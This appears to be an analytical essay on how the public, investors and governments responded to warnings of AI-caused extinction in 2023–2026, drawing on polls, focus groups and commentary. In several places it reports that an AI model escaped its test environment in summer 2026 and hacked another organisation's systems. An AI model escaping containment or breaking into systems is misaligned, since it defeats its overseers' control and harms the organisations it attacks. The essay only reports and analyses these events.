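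For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment that summer and hacked another organisation. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. Catastrophe now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals. Engagious had expected that talking about present harms first would earn enough trust to introduce future ones, and had not expected to need a real example.

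This fits the experience of the campaign against nuclear testing, which grew once radioactive material appeared in milk. But focus groups are weak evidence because they involve few people, who are not a random sample of the country, and one confident speaker can sway the rest. The summary gives neither the number of participants nor their scores. The script for the second round also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising. Either change could have made listeners more receptive, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the break-out.

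In the first round, people supported all six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory reports of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. A campaigner who wants only these policies may not need to frighten anyone about extinction.

But none of the six would halt the development of superintelligence. Voters can accept incident reports because they dislike what chatbots do to children, though few would give up a potentially enormous source of medicines and wealth for that reason. Campaigns for more drastic remedies therefore depend more on people believing in a drastic danger.

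Some conservative men worried that China would carry on if the United States restrained itself. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, which people who make the nuclear comparison often want. Conservatives generally accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

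### Whom people trust

Many people distrust the heads of AI companies, not only the conservatives who were unmoved by Musk, Altman and Amodei. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reported that 54% of people trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI. Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies "a lot", and 34% did not trust them at all. In the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of five countries, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

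Neither survey asked whether people believe executives who say their own products are dangerous. Someone might not want Altman to make any decisions about AI and still take his warning seriously, just as a tobacco executive who admitted that smoking kills would be more convincing than one who denied it.

Toscano and Stone tried to separate the message from the messenger by showing voters quotations without the speakers' names. Pope Leo's statement that the people who build AI must "cultivate moral discernment" got the most agreement, at 60%. Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man came second, at 44%. Altman's hopes for scientific progress got 38%, and 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI may be the best thing civilisation has created.

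We can learn little about the speakers from the order of the quotations, since nobody knew who they were. We can't learn much about the popularity of warnings either, because it is hard to disagree that engineers should have morals, and none of the quotations mentioned extinction. A better experiment would randomly attribute the same warning, such as that AI could kill everyone, to Hinton, Amodei, the Pope or nobody. The differences between the groups would show how much the speaker matters.

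### Doom as a sales pitch

When people distrust executives who warn about AI, they often suspect that the executives have something to gain. A few months after the 2023 Statement, the law professor Ryan Calo asked in Undark why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". He suggested that the warning could serve the companies in two ways. First, reducing present harms takes a lot of money and staff, whereas a response to extinction might consist of vague papers and workshops. Second, a technology that could end humanity must be important, so customers and governments will fear being left behind without it.

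After Coxon's post, Serazio (2026), who studies media and advertising, made the second argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He points out that AI companies have to justify enormous spending on a business that may not be profitable. He writes that a product that could wipe out civilisation "can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He thinks a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, whether or not the speaker intends it.

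Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, calls this "criti-hype", a word that Lee Vinsel, a scholar at Virginia Tech, coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour adds that fear of AI has helped people found companies as well as advertise them. OpenAI's founders justified it in 2015 partly as a safer competitor to DeepMind, which Google had bought. By this reasoning, careless people will build dangerous AI if careful people don't, so a greater danger strengthens the case for funding the careful ones.

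Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, objects to the authority such people enjoy. He thinks technology companies have cultivated a myth of geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand, and now believe it themselves. Journalists then assume that the people who make AI know best what it will do. That assumption deserves scrutiny, because someone can be excellent at training models without having any special knowledge of how governments, armies or markets would respond to them.

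Ball goes too far in calling extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". AI companies may have amplified the idea, but they did not invent it. Ball mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the warnings of the physicist Stephen Hawking, and neither man worked for an AI company.

Another version of the charge concerns regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. A rule requiring expensive safety tests that a trillion-dollar company can easily afford might put a start-up out of business. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state laws that he said were harming start-ups.

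Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei also rejected the accusation and that the technology investor Reid Hoffman defended the company.

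Sacks was himself an investor in AI, and strict rules could reduce the value of such investments, but he could still be right about Anthropic. A safety law can favour large companies even if everyone who supported it was sincere, so legislators have to examine how each law would affect small developers rather than guess at its supporters' motives. Companies' behaviour can also be evidence against the theory. Calo noted that Altman signed the Statement yet threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe if European rules became too burdensome. This suggests that Altman did not welcome every rule that might hurt smaller rivals, though it also supports Calo's suspicion that he wanted easy ones.

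### Hubinger's post and the share sale

When Hubinger backed Coxon in September 2026, Anthropic was weeks away from a public share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people therefore took his post either as a terrible blunder or as "a calculated dose of fear marketing".

Financial journalists disagreed about whether the post would help or hurt the sale. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* said it could complicate the sale. But according to Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, investors were not put off, and the prospect of an apocalypse was "surprisingly bullish". If Peck is right, the warning did Anthropic little harm with investors. The marketing theory is therefore possible but unconfirmed, because investors may have ignored the post or been optimistic about Anthropic for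 other reasons.

An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and pointed to its safety tests and its policy on when to slow development, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. This reads like an attempt to reassure people rather than welcome the publicity, but a company that had planned the post might have said the same.

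Later that month Reuters reported that Anthropic would warn potential investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This is weak evidence for either side, because companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks, and their lawyers have good reason to list every danger a shareholder might later sue over. It would also have been strange to leave out extinction after several years of public statements about it.

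In a blog post quoting the Reuters story, the software developer Manton Reece (2026) said he was tired of the "extreme rhetoric" and increasingly thought the risk to humanity was zero. He still wanted companies to be careful and called OpenAI's decision to scrap a model, GPT-6.1, over safety "a good sign". One blogger's reaction doesn't show what the public thinks, but it resembles that of the people in the dial tests who supported safety rules without fearing a catastrophe.

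### Did the warnings begin with the companies?

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that warnings of extinction are not mainly meant to enrich AI companies, because people with no stake in the companies are not much less worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for research on AI safety. Many of the scientists who signed the 2023 Statement were also academics with no AI product to sell.

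Calo would answer that academics can benefit too. Fear of extinction brings grants to some laboratories and makes the whole field seem important. But most AI researchers don't study safety, and a professor who works on medical imaging has little to gain from telling people that AI may kill them. Worried researchers may have been more willing to answer the survey, and the question also covered outcomes less severe than extinction. Even so, a marketing campaign by a few companies doesn't easily explain the result.

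The dates also count against the theory that AI companies' warnings about extinction are marketing. Alexander links to a 62-page discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei, Yudkowsky and others debated how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, when he was an ordinary OpenAI employee, Amodei said he feared that companies would neglect safety as they raced to build AI first.

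Krueger made the same point to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he called the idea that talk of extinction was a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because the concerns were decades old. He acknowledged that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thought they were mainly desperate, because they believe they are a few years from building something that frightens them and want somebody to stop the race.

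This history shows that Amodei did not make up his fears to sell shares in Anthropic, but money could still have influenced him since. When a belief someone has held for years becomes more useful to him, he can start to repeat it more often or stop looking for reasons to doubt it. He can also draw the conclusion that suits him. For example, someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone might decide either to stop building it or to build it first, and he would get rich only by building it.

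Alexander also says that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Telling the public that your product may kill them does invite lawsuits, hostile politicians and bans. But Peck's account suggests that investors were forgiving, at least at first, and a company might try such a plot even if it were foolish.

His arguments work best against people who claim that the warnings are lies, which the more careful critics don't claim. Calo thinks most people who signed the Statement were genuinely worried, Seymour doesn't doubt Coxon's or Hubinger's good faith, and Serazio says the sales pitch may be unintentional. They are mainly describing the effect of the warnings, which can raise a company's value even when they are sincere. To test whether they do, researchers would have to measure what customers and investors do after a warning, since the speaker's sincerity isn't evidence either way.

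Whether the warning is true is also a separate question from whether it is sincere or sells products. A smoke-alarm salesman has a motive to tell you that your house could burn down, but the risk is still real. His motive should lead you to check the wiring yourself or ask somebody who sells nothing, rather than rely on his word alone.

Seymour does offer an argument about the danger itself, which is that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that people who fear superintelligence confuse a convenient way of describing a program with a real cause of what it does. If he is right, much of the talk about AI "wanting" to survive is misleading. But a faulty thermostat can overheat a house without wanting anything. The model that broke out in the summer of 2026 hacked another organisation's systems whether or not it had goals in Seymour's sense, so his argument rules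 out less than he suggests.

### Signals that should raise trust

A warning is stronger evidence of what a speaker believes if she would have been unlikely to give it without believing it. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that the head of an AI company believes a warning about extinction. Her company gains from the attention, so she might have a 90% chance of giving the warning if she believes it and a 60% chance if she doesn't. Hearing it from her should then raise your estimate that she believes it only from 50% to 60%.

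Now suppose she resigns and gives up a fortune to say it. Perhaps 20% of people who believed the warning would do this, but perhaps only 1% of those who didn't. Your estimate that she believes it should rise to about 95%. The numbers are invented, but they show why an act that would make no sense for someone pretending is more informative than a statement anybody could make.

Some people who warn about AI have acted in this way. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares, according to Alexander. Hinton left his job at Google, and Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned. Forlini says this protects Coxon from being accused of hoping to profit from Anthropic's share sale. The protection is incomplete, because Coxon kept his stake in OpenAI, which was also considering a sale. People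 who resign may also gain fame and new careers, though usually much less money than they gave up.

Statements against interest are a second useful sign. Courts sometimes accept them from people who cannot testify, on the theory that few people invent things that damage themselves. The claim in Hubinger's post that "AI could kill everyone" could help Anthropic, because it implies that the technology is powerful. The post's admission that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence is bad for the company's reputation for safety, because it implies that Anthropic is not in control of what it is building. A listener who suspects marketing should give more weight to the admission than to the claim about extinction.

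Speakers are also easier to believe when they say the same thing as their interests change. Paul Christiano worked on safety at OpenAI, left in 2021 to found a nonprofit and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at "50/50". In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's board, and Axios quoted him saying that without better alignment he expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently. If he had become optimistic when he joined the board, people would have had reason to question the change.

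Details that others can check are perhaps the most valuable, and Coxon gave few. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon revealed no private information about the companies' practices, as Forlini reported. A departing employee may have legal reasons to keep quiet. But if Coxon had named a safety test that the company skipped, regulators could have investigated it without trusting him. The break-out story may have persuaded conservatives in the dial tests partly because they did not have to take an executive's word for it.

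Personal sacrifices and admissions are evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. Members of doomsday sects have given away their homes because they expected the world to end. A listener who is convinced that Coxon or Kokotajlo means what he says should still examine how he reached his estimate, which a resignation does not show.

Listeners should apply the same tests to people who say there is nothing to fear. Alexander points out that LeCun, who is not worried about extinction, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Sacks and Andreessen have invested in AI. These interests don't refute their arguments, just as Amodei's don't refute his. But a reassurance from someone with money in the industry deserves less trust than the same reassurance from an academic like Calo, who gains little if people stop worrying about extinction.

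## Public concern from 2023 to 2026 and what governments did

Within a week of Coxon's post, a Politico poll found that about half of Americans thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing (reported in The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Thinking a warning is sincere doesn't necessarily mean being worried by it or acting on it. Pollsters have measured the worry since 2023, but its effects are harder to determine because governments had several other reasons to act on AI in autumn 2026.

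### One question, asked since 2023

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". The table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned.

| Date | People surveyed | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
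| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

The first two polls took place shortly after the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause, and before the Statement on AI Risk. In the first, people had just answered a question that quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have frightened them. YouGov therefore moved that question to the end of the second poll, let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, and listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, but the result was the same.

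Six months after the Statement, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) put the figure at 43%. MarketingProfs reported that it had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024. YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026) found that it then recovered. Most of these polls have a margin of error of three or four percentage points, so the fall to 36% was probably real, but the difference between 46% in 2023 and 45% in 2026 is too small to be meaningful. After three years of public warnings, Americans were about as concerned as before the Statement.

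The warnings may still have had an effect, since concern might otherwise have kept falling. Concern about extinction may also depend partly on how people feel about AI in general. Between December 2024 and June 2025, it rose from 36% to 43%, and the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society badly rose from 34% to 47%. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, especially among young adults.

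Using AI does not seem to make people less concerned about extinction. In April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age may explain some of this difference, because 60% of adults under 30 were concerned but only 30% of those aged 65 or over were.

### How the wording changes the answer

Other pollsters asked different questions in four polls between October 2025 and September 2026 and got results from 27% to 73%. The lowest comes from a poll for the magazine The Argument, which its director of political data, Jain (2026), discussed in the video *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The highest comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Politico poll and the Yahoo/YouGov survey (2025) fall in between.

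| Poll | Date | People surveyed | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Think it very or somewhat likely that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point | 53% |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | See at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
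| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults | Are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The questions differed between polls, so these figures don't show that fear more than doubled in the summer of 2026. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% could, on the same day, tell The Argument's pollster that extinction was unlikely, Politico's that the risk was moderate or worse, and Quinnipiac's that she was concerned. Quinnipiac's question is also easier to agree with than YouGov's, because AI could threaten human survival without ending it.

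The answers a poll offers can also affect its results. The Yahoo/YouGov survey found that 53% of people thought AI would probably destroy humanity. The following spring, the share who told YouGov they were concerned about this was eight points lower. But 18% chose "not sure" in the spring poll, an option the Yahoo/YouGov question didn't include. Without those people, the spring figure would be 54%, so the whole difference could come from making undecided people pick a side.

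Many people evidently don't have a settled view. In the Yahoo/YouGov survey, 61% thought AI would likely never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it would likely become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24% must have called both likely.

"Somewhat concerned" is also a low bar. In April 2023, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race. AI came fifth of the nine causes in that poll, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% picked nuclear war. So campaigners who compare AI to nuclear war are comparing it to something that most people already fear more.

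### Where extinction ranks

Political scientists use the word salience for how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important. Extinction from AI worried most of the public but had low salience at least until the summer of 2026.

In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 18% of people were very concerned that AI would end the human race. Far more were very concerned about deepfakes (63%), lost privacy (54%) and lost jobs (45%). Even the lowest-ranked of the fifteen other dangers on the list, that AI would reinforce bias, had 37% very concerned. People may reasonably have been less concerned about extinction because they thought it unlikely, but politicians seeking votes still had more reason to focus on the other dangers.

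Jobs and electricity bills are two of the public's concerns about AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to cut jobs. According to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern and 21% named job losses. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% of people opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them.

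The Argument's poll shows most clearly how little expecting extinction from AI affected voters' priorities. Only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves only about 2% who thought it likely and did. So roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who did.

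Someone who expects AI to kill everyone but ranks it below grocery prices might be paralysed by fear, as Witte's model predicts when people see no remedy. Or they may not really believe it and have ticked "likely" loosely, as many people did in the Yahoo/YouGov survey. Jain suggests that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion, where polls gave little sign of how much support Republicans would lose over the end of *Roe v. Wade* until it happened. The poll doesn't show which explanation is right.

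Quinnipiac's September poll gives some support to Jain's. In it, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed since March. The break-outs, Coxon's post and several weeks of headlines about the end of humanity all came between the March and September polls. People seem to have judged AI's effect on their own lives separately from these events.

### Liberals, conservatives and the president

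In 2023 Republicans were, if anything, slightly more worried than Democrats. In August of that year, 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026 concern had risen to 61% among liberals but had hardly changed among conservatives, at 44%.

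The September posts can't explain all of this, because Democrats were already more worried than Republicans before then. Between 18 February and 1 March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 people about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, and 46% of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans. The question also covers nuclear weapons, so it is only a rough guide to views about AI.

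The size of the partisan gap after the posts depends on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, as did 60% of Trump voters. A few days later, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The groups differ more about how grave the danger is than about whether it exists. Even so, Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call the destruction of humanity "almost certain", according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026).

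President Trump is probably part of the reason. He has treated AI as an economic priority and dismissed warnings about extinction, and voters often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they support. Democrats may also distrust the AI industry because he promotes it. The divide extends to other questions about AI, as we would expect if this were true. In the Annenberg survey, 50% of employed Democrats worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. Democrats seem to have turned against AI generally, and extinction is one of their several objections.

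Harris and Trump voters are closer on what to do about AI than they are in the "very serious" figures. Politico asked whether companies should pause development because AI is already "good enough" or continue because of the benefits. Harris voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%. Trump voters also preferred one, by 44% to 40%, despite the president's position.

### What governments and companies did

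Several announcements about AI safety followed in the autumn. The warnings had added to pressure from the break-outs, which had already drawn in regulators. The US Federal Trade Commission began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The European Commission gained new powers over AI companies on 2 August. By December, Reuters reported, it was planning formal investigations of the same two companies.

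Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The United States was also about to elect a new Congress.

On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's post, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The first deadlines came later. On 3 December, Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

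The main evidence that the warnings contributed to the Accord is its timing. Trump dismissed talk of extinction in mid-September, but by the end of the month he had signed an agreement about safety. A poll showing that most of his own voters saw a real risk, five weeks before an election, would have given him a reason to sign, as would the break-outs. The companies had their own reasons, since voluntary promises might head off stricter laws, and Amodei, Altman and Musk had already called for slower development. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, Trump also ordered federal agencies on the day of the signing to call all AI "Super Intelligence", which suggests that the idea had not frightened him.

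On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) pointed out that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Governments have held meetings like this since the British summit of 2023, so a similar declaration might well have appeared without Coxon. The promise to share alerts suggests that the break-outs influenced the text more than any forecast of extinction did.

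**The United Nations.** On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The September warnings may not have prompted his call, because he had already said in June 2023, two weeks after the Statement on AI Risk, that he favoured an agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. His term also ends in December 2026, and officials often make a last appeal before they leave. Two days before his call, governments agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. The warnings may not have prompted that agreement either, since The Science Diplomat reported that it followed 13 years of discussion.

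Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November 2026 midterm elections. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* describes AI as a newly prominent issue, on which candidates of both parties talked about present harms: lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by the newsletter Transformer, judged that AI did not decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly, while groups that favour safety rules did well. That helps the people who warn of extinction, but candidates backed by the pro-safety groups may have won by talking about electricity bills.

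On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Of the responses, this was the most closely linked to the warnings, since Coxon had worked for Anthropic and Hubinger still did. Within days of Coxon's post, Amodei had also published an essay urging the leading American companies to slow down together.

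Even here, the posts may not have caused the decision. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei could all have been reacting to the same worries inside the company, and employees of several laboratories had already asked in July for ways to pace development. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it a reason to look careful. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which looks more like a response to cyberattacks than to the risk of extinction.

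The delay to dangerous capabilities would also be small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated a median of two to three days.

The break-outs, investigations, cyberattacks and election would have happened even if Coxon had kept his job and said nothing. Without his posts, the Accord might have come later or been weaker, and Amodei might have waited longer before calling for a slowdown. Present evidence probably doesn't support crediting the posts with more than that.

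### Did the public mobilise?

In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues claimed in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that three years of prominent warnings about extinction had not led to mass mobilisation. They also argued that when the public doesn't rank an issue highly, politicians, officials and lobbyists decide what happens, and they expected this to favour the AI industry.

Coxon's post refutes one conclusion people might draw from their paper, that a warning of extinction cannot get the public's attention. Politicians noticed too. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, who wanted to "pump the brakes until we have rules in place" and called for mandatory safeguards and testing. In Britain, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after that week's warnings.

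But sustained mobilisation means that people keep joining groups, giving money, marching, writing to politicians or changing their votes. The best evidence of this from autumn 2026, the success of pro-safety groups in the elections, is indirect. Three months is too short to know whether anything like the nuclear freeze movement is beginning.

It is unclear whether the worry lasted. No pollster seems to have published a new result on extinction between October and early December. YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) dates from 5 November, but it covers effects on society in general. If YouGov repeated its extinction question in early 2027, the results could show whether concern had stayed above the 45% of spring 2026 and whether conservatives' views had changed.

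Autumn 2026 is also a poor test of whether extinction warnings work on their own, because the break-outs came first. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people respond to vivid events that have already happened, and a model hacking into another organisation is such an event. A supporter of blunt warnings could reply that the break-outs produced no comparable uproar until Coxon and Hubinger said what they might lead to. Both could be right, since people may need both an event that makes the warning believable and somebody to explain why the event matters.

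The events of that autumn do fit what Trippenbach and colleagues said about who makes policy when salience is low. Voters had little direct part when a president and a handful of companies agreed on voluntary commitments, or when one chief executive decided to delay a model.

### Fear, paralysis and doing too little

The September polls count against the idea that fear of extinction makes people give up. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival, and 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given a choice of four speeds, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. The CBS News poll *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. People who had given up might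 be expected to show indifference or say that nothing would help.

Agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, though, so these answers can't rule out a milder paralysis in which people approve of remedies but don't pursue them. Support for rules may also have little to do with extinction. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 75% already wanted more regulation of AI, at a time when only 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race. When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

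In April 2023, YouGov tested whether mentioning a warning changes support for a six-month pause by randomly giving people different versions of a question. Support was 57% among those who read only the proposal, 61% among those who also read about the Future of Life Institute's letter and its warning, and 60% among those who read the critics' reply as well. With about 330 people in each group, the four-point difference between the first two could easily be chance. Most people apparently supported a pause even without reading the warning.

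Whether governments have under-reacted depends on how large the danger is. If Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% risk within a decade is roughly right, auditors by New Year, a declaration without deadlines and a delay worth two or three days of progress are a very small response. If Newport is right that today's kind of AI cannot become superintelligent on its own, these measures have imposed little burden and may still catch some of the ordinary failures that let models break out.

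The party divide could matter more from January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation is now much more likely, but Democrats would still need Trump to change his mind and sign a bill, or enough Republican votes to reach the two-thirds of both houses required to override his veto. Republican politicians who want to cooperate can point out that 60% of Trump voters see at least a moderate risk. Cooperating will be harder if their voters come to see fear of extinction as a Democratic cause. Conservatives' concern has not risen since 2023, even though AI has become far more capable.
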